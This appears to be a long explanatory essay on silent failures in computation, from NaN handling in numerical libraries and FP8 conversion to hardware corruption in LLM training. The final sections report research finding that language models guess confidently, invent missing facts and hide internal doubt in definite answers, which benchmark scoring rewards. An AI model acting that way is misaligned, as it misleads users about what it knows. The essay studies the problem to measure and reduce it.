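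The mathematical reasons matter because some NaNs are harmless. When α = 0, users don't expect the contents of A and B, including any NaNs, to affect αAB + βC. In a LAPACK eigenvalue routine related to Kahan's example, a rare overflow can lead to NaNs. Checking at every step would be slow, so the routine checks once every 128 steps and handles any NaN itself.

It is hard to find every place where a NaN gets lost, so the proposal also includes a way to report NaNs directly. Many LAPACK routines already return a status code, INFO. In the new versions, programmers could choose what to check:

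- nothing
- only the errors that LAPACK checks for today
- also infinities and NaNs in the routine's inputs and outputs
- also those in the LAPACK routines that it uses internally

They could also choose how much detail to get, from the status code alone to a full report they can log. With input checking on, the two-by-two example would return INFO = −3, because the third argument, A, contains a NaN. The calculation would usually continue. Routines with the old names would behave as they do now, so existing programs would not break, but they would not get the new reports.

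By September 2026, the rule was part of a grading scheme proposed in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026). The scheme gives a library an A, B or C for accuracy and a pass or fail for exceptions, where a single counterexample is enough to fail. But the paper lists the tests for exception handling as future work. Until then, according to the paper, users must "acknowledge and live with" longstanding inconsistencies.

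Some tests would be easy, such as putting a NaN in the input and checking whether one comes out. Others could insert false NaNs or infinities partway through a calculation. *When Numerical Code Silently Fails* (Vanover, 2026) describes EXCVATE, a tool that uses this technique, called spoofing, to find hidden failures. Tests would also have to allow for different algorithms. In ordinary matrix multiplication, a NaN in one row of A affects only the same row of the product, but in faster methods like Strassen's it can spread to other rows.

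### What max(NaN, 5) should return

People disagree about what counts as losing a NaN. Kahan wrote in 1997 that there were good reasons to define max(NaN, 5) as 5, though he acknowledged that many would disagree. One good reason is that a NaN can stand for missing data. If a weather station failed to record one day's temperature, its highest recorded temperature is still the maximum of the other days. But if the NaN came from a failed calculation, the correct value might have been 7, which would make 5 the wrong maximum.

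People use NaN both for missing data and for the results of invalid calculations, so a program can't always tell the two apart. Some statistical software marks missing data with its own kind of NaN. R, for example, stores the number 1954 in the NaN's spare bits, according to Fog.

The 2008 edition of IEEE 754 took Kahan's side, with a function `maxNum` that returned 5. But it had a flaw involving *signalling NaNs*, a rare kind that raises the invalid-operation exception when an operation uses one. `maxNum` turned a signalling NaN into an ordinary NaN, which the next `maxNum` then ignored. So the maximum of 1, a signalling NaN and 2 depended on the grouping:

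- If the program first compared 1 with the signalling NaN, it got NaN. Comparing that with 2 gave 2.
- If it first compared the signalling NaN with 2, it again got NaN. Comparing 1 with that gave 1.

Parallel computers split long lists into pieces and combine the results, so the grouping can vary between machines. With the maximum operations in the 2008 edition of the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, the result could depend on that grouping when the list contained NaNs. The 2019 edition replaced them with operations that avoid this problem, and it supports both sides of the dispute over whether a maximum should return NaN or ignore it. Given 5 and a NaN, `maximum` returns NaN and `maximumNumber` returns 5.

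Many processors neither consistently pass on NaNs nor consistently ignore them when taking a maximum. On common x86 processors, the relevant instructions return the second input if either is NaN, so max(NaN, 5) is 5 but max(5, NaN) is NaN. This rule gives 4 when applied from left to right to [1, 5, NaN, 4], the same wrong answer as the hand-written loop. Vanover's example of a silent failure involves one of these instructions and compiler changes that are hard for programmers to see. Demmel and colleagues expected the 2019 definitions to take a while to reach compilers, so they advised against relying on built-in maximum functions to pass on NaNs.

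### Exception flags that nobody reads

An exception flag can reveal an invalid operation even after a comparison has discarded the resulting NaN. But someone has to read the flag, and for several reasons people often don't or can't.

Exception flags are set by operations, so they can miss a NaN that was already in the input. If a program reads a NaN from a file and adds 3, the result is NaN but no flag is set, because adding a number to an ordinary NaN is not an invalid operation. Demmel and colleagues therefore check the data itself for NaNs.

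Languages and compilers don't always support exception flags properly either. The C and Fortran standards describe how to read them, but whether the flags are available depends on the compiler and the hardware. By default, many compilers assume that the program won't read the flags, so they may move or remove an operation that would have set one.

Reading flags can also be slow. Fog explains that because modern processors work on many instructions at once, often out of order, they have to finish all earlier floating-point instructions before they can report valid flags. Parallelism also causes problems for traps. If one instruction operates on 16 numbers and several cause exceptions, current processors trap only once, so the number of exceptions a program detects can depend on how the compiler arranged the work. Fog would rather let NaNs and infinities propagate and check for them at the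 end, which takes almost no extra time. But this can't detect underflow or rounding, and it fails if one of the operations above drops the NaN.

The problem is worst on graphics processors (GPUs), which now do much of the world's heavy numerical work. Allred and colleagues write that GPU programs lack the exception-handling mechanisms available on ordinary processors. This is one reason Demmel and colleagues decided not to rely on flags. A LAPACK routine may hand its matrix multiplications to a GPU, where the program can't read flags to find out what went wrong.

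Programmers can instead use extra software such as GPU-FPX, part of Allred and colleagues' toolkit, which adds its own checks to GPU programs. They ran it on a sample turbulence simulation from the documentation of a fluid-dynamics package, and it reported three NaNs, one infinity and two divisions by zero. These may have been harmless, but without such a tool the user would not have known to check whether they were.

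### The Roborace crash

In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace series turned right at the start of its lap and drove into a wall. One of the team's engineers explained the crash on Reddit, and most of the public account comes from those comments.

*Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) traces the crash to a preparatory lap with a human driver, when something turned the steering signal into NaN and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car was then allowed to drive itself, it accelerated normally with its wheels still turned. *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (Engadget, 2020) reports that the engineer suspected a short spike in the controller's inputs. The car's planned route was fine, and the logs showed the controller trying to steer left.

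Neither report explains how a NaN became a full right turn, but the code that keeps commands within limits may have caused it. Suppose 1 means fully right and −1 means fully left, and the software takes the smaller of the command and 1, then the larger of that result and −1. Under the x86 rule, the smaller of NaN and 1 is 1, and the larger of 1 and −1 is 1, so the NaN becomes an ordinary command to turn fully right.

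Stumpf reports that the team's checks covered only valid numbers. The engineer said the team had not expected a NaN there. The NaN appeared on the team's monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators usually looked only at the failure indicators, which were all green.

### England's lost COVID-19 cases

Data can also go missing without producing a NaN. In autumn 2020, Public Health England collected positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories and passed them to contact tracers, who asked infected people for their recent contacts and told those contacts to isolate. Part of the process used an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and any rows beyond that limit were left out.

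*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) reports that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October, or 15–20% of all cases, did not reach the tracers on time. Those people still got their test results, but tracers were late in reaching an estimated 48,000 contacts. There was little sign of this in the official figures, which averaged 4,853 new cases a day in the week before the discovery, then jumped to 21,140 on 4 October as the missing cases came in. Comparing the number of rows sent with the number received could have exposed the error.

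Fetzer and Graeber used the accident to estimate the effect of contact tracing. Some areas had lost many more cases than others, apparently by chance. They worked out how many cases had reached the tracers late in each of 315 local districts, then compared the changes in infections and deaths between badly affected and less affected districts. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affected all districts equally. It assumes that the districts would have followed similar trends without the error.

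Their estimates ranged from 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and from 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths. They warned readers not to take these figures at face value, partly because infections spread between districts. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), estimated that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than late tracing.

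A later study of individual records found much less harm. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same time. Tracing took a median of six days from the test for the delayed cases and three for the others. They expected the clearest effect among the contacts of people whom the delayed cases had infected. Outside the household, 7.9% of these contacts became infected, against 5.9% in the comparison group. But most contacts lived in the same household, and the overall rates were nearly equal, at 5.8% and 5.7%. They found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

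Findlater and colleagues suggest that Fetzer and Graeber may have overestimated the harm, because they identified the affected cases less precisely and infections were already rising faster in some regions. But Findlater's study could follow only reported contacts, and deaths were too rare for it to detect a small effect. Several members of Findlater's team also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over Public Health England's work on infectious disease. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, found one high-quality natural experiment on the tracing failure and judged that the experiment's results did not suggest an effect.

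Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate amounts to about eight extra infections for every delayed case, which is a lot for a delay of about three days. Chains of infection could in principle produce that many, but the individual records give little support for it. The spreadsheet error clearly delayed contact tracing, but the claim that it caused more than 1,500 deaths is doubtful.

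## Overflow and NaN in neural-network training and serving

Neural networks mostly use small number formats, which overflow most easily, so their engineers soon have to choose whether a program should halt, flag the overflow or continue. To train a network, a program feeds it a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then computes the *gradients*, which show how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters (also called *weights*) to reduce the loss. Training a large model takes many thousands of these steps.

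### Loss scaling

The 16-bit format binary16 has too narrow a range for many gradients. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero and the weight doesn't change. This failure is silent because gradients can also be zero in normal training.

*Mixed Precision Training* (2017) describes a remedy called *loss scaling*. The program multiplies the loss by a constant before computing the gradients, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor. It then divides the gradients by that factor before changing the weights. One object-detection network failed to train without scaling but matched the accuracy of 32-bit training with a factor of only 8. Other networks trained with factors of up to about 32,000.

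If the factor is too large, gradients overflow. An update would then put infinities and NaNs into the weights, and since every later step starts from those weights, the damage would be permanent. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, therefore has a tool called GradScaler that adjusts the factor during training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains this method, *dynamic loss scaling*, which works roughly as follows:

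1. Multiply the loss by the current scale, such as 65,536.
2. Compute the gradients, mostly in 16 bits.
3. Check them for infinities and NaNs.
4. If there are any, discard all the gradients from this step, leave the weights alone and lower the scale.
5. If there are none, divide the gradients by the scale and update a 32-bit copy of the weights. After a run of clean steps, raise the scale.

Suppose one gradient is 10⁻⁸ and another is 1.5. At a scale of 65,536 the small one becomes about 0.00066, which binary16 can store, but the large one becomes 98,304 and overflows to infinity. The program skips the update and, say, halves the scale. If the next batch has similar gradients, they become about 0.00033 and 49,152, and both fit.

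Dynamic loss scaling keeps raising the scale until something overflows. Overflow produces an infinity or NaN that the program can detect, while underflow produces an ordinary zero. The method therefore risks occasional loud failures to prevent many, though not all, silent ones. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, every gradient in the network's first layer was zero without scaling, and over a third were still zero at a scale of 65,536.

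Discarding the result and continuing works well here because engineers expect the fault and know its usual cause. All the gradients also pass through one check before they can change a weight, so a NaN is unlikely to disappear in a comparison first. A skipped update wastes only one batch out of thousands, and the training program can move on to the next batch, whereas Hauser's program for multiplying a long list of numbers had to repeat its work after an overflow.

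The check doesn't show why a gradient is NaN. If a bug computes 0/0 in every step, lowering the loss scale won't help. The program will keep skipping updates and lowering the scale while the model learns nothing, unless somebody notices how many steps in a row it has skipped.

### Converting 500 to eight bits

Newer chips also calculate with 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 bit patterns. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of several chip makers and technology companies, defines two formats. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three significand bits, while E5M2 has five and two. E5M2 is less precise but has a wider range, with finite values up to 57,344. According to ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*, E4M3 is mostly used for weights and E5M2 for gradients.

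E4M3 has no infinity and only two bit patterns for NaN, one for each sign, so its largest number is 448. If it followed the usual IEEE pattern and reserved its highest exponent for infinity and NaN, its largest number would be 240.

To convert 500 to E4M3, a program first rounds it to three significand bits, ignoring the format's limit of 448. Rounded values of this size are 32 apart, so the nearest two are 480 and 512, and 512 is closer. Since 512 is above the limit, the result is 448 in saturating mode and NaN in non-saturating mode.

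| Input | E4M3, saturating | E4M3, non-saturating | E5M2, saturating | E5M2, non-saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 448 | 448 | 448 | 448 |
| 500 | 448 | NaN | 512 | 512 |
| 70,000 | 448 | NaN | 57,344 | ∞ |
| ∞ | 448 | NaN | 57,344 | ∞ |
| NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN |

The specification requires every implementation to offer both modes but doesn't name a default, so whoever writes the software chooses the mode, and a user may not know about the choice. The specification also doesn't require exception flags or any other exception handling during conversion.

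Saturating can be reasonable because it turns 500 into 448, which is only about 10% too low, whereas a single NaN can spoil everything computed from it. But it also turns 70,000, or an infinity left by an earlier overflow, into 448. Saturation would also defeat dynamic loss scaling if a program applied it before checking the gradients, because an overflowed gradient would look like an ordinary large number and the program would never lower the scale.

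According to fprox's *OCP MX Scaling Formats*, the 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats have no special values. Like a 16-bit integer, they cannot store a NaN, so any warning has to be sent separately.

Engineers try to avoid overflow by dividing numbers by a scale before converting them to a lower-precision format, then multiplying by it afterwards. In the MXFP8 format, for example, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Scaling works as long as the scale suits the numbers.

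### How a NaN became an exclamation mark

A language model writes one *token* at a time, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary code then uses the scores to pick one. In the blog post *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug*, viplismism (2026) investigated why Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images, sometimes produced nothing but exclamation marks on vLLM, a program for running language models.

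vLLM stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Users can save memory by storing them in E4M3. With the settings that triggered the bug, vLLM set the scale for the keys only once, by dividing the largest key in the first request by 200. If that key was 5, the scale was 0.025. A key of 20 in a later request would then become 20/0.025 = 800. Because the conversion saturates at 448, vLLM would store 448 and read it back as 448 × 0.025 = 11.2, as it would for keys of 15 and 50.

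It is less clear how these clipped numbers produced a NaN. viplismism suggests that many became identical, so their variance should have been zero, but rounding made it slightly negative and taking its square root gave a NaN. This is arithmetically possible, but the blog's example calculates the variance of the clipped keys directly. A model first uses keys to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, so the first NaN may have arisen somewhere else.

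Once there is a NaN among the keys, it is easy to follow:

1. The model compares the current token with the key of each earlier token. The comparison with the NaN key gives NaN.
2. It converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, which involves dividing by their total. The total is NaN, so every weight is NaN.
3. The NaNs pass through the remaining layers, until the score of every token in the vocabulary is NaN.
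4. A function called argmax searches for the highest score. It starts with token 0 and switches only when it finds a higher score. No comparison with NaN is true, so it returns 0.
5. In Qwen's vocabulary, token 0 is "!".

The same thing happens for the next token, so the model writes another exclamation mark. Demmel and colleagues want the similar BLAS routine ISAMAX to return the position of the first NaN, but using that rule for argmax would not have helped here, because that position is also 0. A position is a whole number and can't be NaN, so the program has to check the score itself before using the token.

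A person reading the output would know at once that something was wrong, but other software would receive valid text. viplismism reports that later requests also failed, even simple text ones, until someone restarted the server. The recommended fix is to store the keys and values in their original format, which takes about twice as much memory.

Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from the scores those answers receive. When Zhang used 8-bit numbers in the model's output layer, the token scores became NaN and the text degenerated, yet the program finished normally. Five of the seven failures Zhang met on the Blackwell hardware gave no error.

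One of the others began with a list of layers to keep in 16 bits. The software matched names too loosely, so an entry for "mlp.gate" also kept a different layer, "gate_up_proj", in 16 bits. The run produced no NaN, but it used a different mix of formats from the one Zhang had intended.

Zhang added checks that turn such failures into errors. One compares an 8-bit layer's output with a more precise calculation and stops the run if the relative error exceeds 0.25, well above the roughly 0.03 to 0.05 measured in healthy layers. Another compares the lists of layers that use 8-bit numbers in the two halves of the system. Each of these checks caught a real fault that the others missed. Zhang also describes how to measure how many faults the checks detect and how often they raise false alarms, by introducing faults on purpose.

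### Hardware that returns wrong numbers

A NaN is at least evidence that something went wrong. A defective chip can instead return an ordinary but incorrect number. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. It is rare on any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. Google estimated that it would happen every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. They had removed other sources of variation, so healthy servers gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. To measure the errors at different stages, they replaced the faulty server's results with correct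 ones after each part of the calculation in some runs, after each training step in others, and not at all in the rest.

On the worst server, about 2.9% of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. Some of the wrong numbers were more than a hundred times too large or too small, but the error in the gradients for a single step never exceeded 5.1% of their true size.

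When Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate while training models from scratch, the loss looked identical on healthy and faulty servers, but the weights drifted steadily apart. This drift wasn't necessarily harmful, since models can reach similar accuracy with different weights. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, and most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. On a reading test called CosmosQA, their models disagreed with the healthy server's model on at most about 6% of the answers, while changing only the order of the training examples altered 6.7%.

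The exception was one server whose loss suddenly jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA. The resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model scored about 91%. Two other servers had earlier jumps in loss, but training recovered. So a wrong number often does no lasting harm, but a normal-looking loss is poor evidence that the hardware is working. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty server, which probably makes the effects larger than if that server were one of thousands.

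The size of a jump in the loss does not reliably indicate the lasting damage from an error. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations in two small language models, flipping four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in 1% of the training steps. Errors in many parts of the model made the loss jump, but later steps largely repaired the damage. Errors in the keys, and in the *queries* that the model compares with them, barely changed the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end.

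Xia and colleagues detect faults in the queries and keys by calculating them twice and comparing the results. For most other parts of the forward pass, they look for unusual changes in the size of the numbers, which takes less computation. They protect the gradients with a form of loss scaling. A fault that flips an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, sometimes by an enormous factor, while a flip from 1 to 0 makes it smaller, which does much less harm. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so scaling gradients up reduces the chance that a flipped bit will make one huge. With all three protections, training took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

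Faulty chips can cause visible failures as well as silent ones. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that corrupted calculations could cause NaNs, brief jumps in the loss or lasting drift. Repeating the latest training step when a check detected a problem reduced the damage. This is similar to the remedy used in loss scaling, but it works only if the fault is detected, and some faults may leave no detectable sign.

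Even a crash can mislead engineers about its cause. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. One GPU corrupted a table that assigned tokens to different parts of a model, and the program crashed a few lines later, at a correct line of code. The argument for trapping assumes that a program stops where the error occurs, but the hardware didn't detect this error, so the program could stop only when a later operation became impossible.

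In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step every time. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for such a bug before they suspected the hardware.

Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular data. Zheng and colleagues built a system that repeats the original training work on two groups of machines and looks for the first difference in their results. The calculations must be fully repeatable, but this requirement had almost no effect on training speed at ByteDance. The system has handled 40 incidents and reduced diagnosis time from days to less than an hour.

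### Silent errors in training software

Software bugs can also corrupt training silently. In 2022, the developers of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, split it across many GPUs but kept identical copies of some small layers on several of them. A bug applied *gradient clipping*, which limits the size of the gradients, to only one of the copies, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Every number was valid, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else.

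Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, use this case to introduce TrainCheck, a tool that looks for broken rules during training, such as the rule that copies of the same weights should stay identical. Writing all the rules by hand would be slow, so TrainCheck records the behavior of programs believed to be correct, infers which relationships always hold and under what conditions, and checks them in new programs.

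Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that they reproduced. In one, a missing instruction caused old gradients to accumulate. In another, several data-loading processes used the same random seed and so supplied identical data. TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20, each within one step of the error taking effect. Methods based on unusual loss or accuracy together detected only 2, both cases in which the model had stopped learning completely.

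TrainCheck's false-alarm rate stayed below 2% on programs without known bugs when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. But it checks only for incorrect behaviour, so it wouldn't flag a poor choice of settings. It also missed an error that ended training too early, because each step was correct and the mistake was in the planned number of steps.

*torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing a model before training, examined 18 of the errors released with TrainCheck and found that such tests could not catch 15 of them. Those 15 arose in places such as the training loop, the communication between GPUs and the underlying libraries, rather than in the model.

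### The decline in Claude's answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic later published a postmortem that blamed three separate infrastructure faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

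InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults were intermittent and at first looked like normal variation. This probably helps explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed them. A language model's answers vary anyway, so a fault that affects only some requests may barely change an average score. Most of the affected answers would also have been readable text, unlike a row of exclamation marks. One user could not easily tell whether a poor answer came from a fault or from bad luck, and the main evidence was the number of complaints.

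On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes and taken steps to correct each one. It closed the incident five days later.

### How long the faults took to find

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the problems recorded in 778,135 training jobs over three months, and separates failures with a clear error message from those without one.

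| Fault | First sign | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow during loss scaling | Infinity or NaN in the gradients | Detected in the same step |
| Failures with a clear error message at ByteDance | Error message or exit code | About a minute to detect, 2–15 minutes to locate |
| A communication failure at ByteDance | Training stopped making progress | More than 1.5 hours to diagnose |
| A defective GPU at ByteDance | Errors that engineers could not reliably reproduce | More than 8 hours of testing to locate |
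| BLOOM-176B | None in the loss or accuracy | 10 days to detect |
| Claude in 2025 | Complaints about worse answers | More than a month from the first decline to the announcement of the causes |

Faults marked by an explicit signal, such as a NaN, were clearly faster to detect, but the signal didn't always make the cause easy to find. Wan and colleagues put NaNs in the same category as stalled jobs, because a NaN can come from bad data, a programming mistake or faulty hardware. In one month, their largest jobs had four NaN incidents, three caused by the infrastructure and one by the users' code.

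These cases are not a random sample, because people write about the faults that caused them trouble, and nobody can measure the delay for an undiscovered fault. This probably makes unmarked faults look easier to find than they are. The delay also depends on what people check. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug at small scale, it first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatched weights in the third.

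## Why trained models answer unfamiliar inputs, and how detectors flag them

An unfamiliar input such as the bicycle photograph normally produces no NaN, just an ordinary score for each class. A last step, *softmax*, turns the scores f₁, f₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

People usually read the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence. With two classes, it equals 1/(1 + e^−margin), where the margin is the larger score minus the smaller one.

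Suppose a linear model scores a photograph one point higher for "cat" than for "dog". Its confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Multiplying every input number by ten raises the margin to ten points (assuming the model adds no constant) and the confidence to 0.99995, even though the picture contains no new evidence of a cat. Because the two confidences must add up to 1, the model also cannot output "neither" when the photograph shows a bicycle.

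### Confidence far from the training data

The same thing happens in many real networks, which aren't linear but come close enough. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. Its units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula in each.

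The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the path of αx can't leave a region and return. There are finitely many regions, so the path must eventually stay in one. There, the margin between two classes is α·m + b, where m and b are fixed. If m is 0.5 and b is −2, the margin is 3 at α = 10 and 8 at α = 20, so the confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.9997, and it approaches 1 as α grows further.

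The theorem holds for almost every direction under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear formula apart from the constant. Dividing all the scores by a fixed "temperature", a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays the effect. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, so that with ten classes each gets a probability of about 10%.

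Pixel values have limits, so a real image can't be scaled forever, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling was needed by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. A simple range check would reject most of these inputs. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%.

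They also trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including noise that a search procedure had altered to raise the confidence. The animal-and-vehicle network's average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the minimum for ten classes, with no loss of accuracy on its usual images. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. On photographs of everyday objects, which were more like the training images, it stayed at 76.4%. So this kind of training lowers a network's confidence on some unfamiliar inputs, but it works worst on those that look most like familiar ones.

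### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant. This was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best single prediction a model could make without using its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that is a probability of 10% for each class. The trend appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as blur, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from another country.

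Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights respond to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the output consists mostly of biases. They also computed the output from the biases alone, and it was close to the optimal constant solution.

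The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Multiplying an image by ten makes its familiar patterns ten times stronger, whereas blurring or redrawing it weakens them. Hein's measurements also fit the drift. The animal-and-vehicle network was 94.9% confident on its own test images and 74% to 83% confident on noise and four other datasets, so its confidence fell but stayed far above 10%.

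Designers can use this drift by choosing what a network predicts so that the constant it drifts towards leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images got noisier. Standard classifiers that earned similar rewards on familiar images almost never abstained, because the constant they drifted towards was still a choice among the ten classes.

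This is an easy way to get a safe default, but there are exceptions. Images altered to fool a network pushed its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise did the same to a network that guessed people's ages, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They acknowledge that they can't yet say when predictions will drift toward the constant, so relying on this drift alone would be unwise.

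### Why language models guess

A language model also produces a valid output for every valid input. "I don't know" is one possible output, and the model will write it only if training has made it likely enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both make it too unlikely. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

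Part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Anyone can use such a model to check statements by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If no checker can tell true birthdays from false ones, because birthdays follow no pattern, then a model that imitates the text well must sometimes produce false ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

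Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain instead, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

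They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its formula gives 3.) Kang's penalty of 4 points corresponds to a target of 80%.

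Scoring is probably not the whole explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters, whose judgments guide later training, to prefer answers that agree with them. The scoring explanation has the practical advantage that people can test it by changing the scores.

### AbstentionBench and a newer test

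*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 language models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user writes that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing counts as abstaining.

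Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same family. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were made from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when abstaining was right, even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. They often invented the missing fact. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

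*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers don't reflect them. This resembles an exception flag that is set but never checked by later code. In Kirichenko's tests, instructions that described when to abstain made models abstain more often without causing many needless refusals, so at least part of the problem lies in the models' default behavior.

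A separate comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues fits Kalai's account. They compared versions of one family of models from each stage of its later training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse when they learned from automatic checks that rewarded only correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that this reward caused the decline. Another model scored the responses, and it agreed with people on 88% of a sample.

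The models in AbstentionBench are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among four options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both offered an explicit option to abstain. The table covers four of the models. Its shares of right and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the paper's published rates.

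| Model | Right answer offered: correct | Right answer offered: wrong | Right answer offered: abstained | Right answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 2% |

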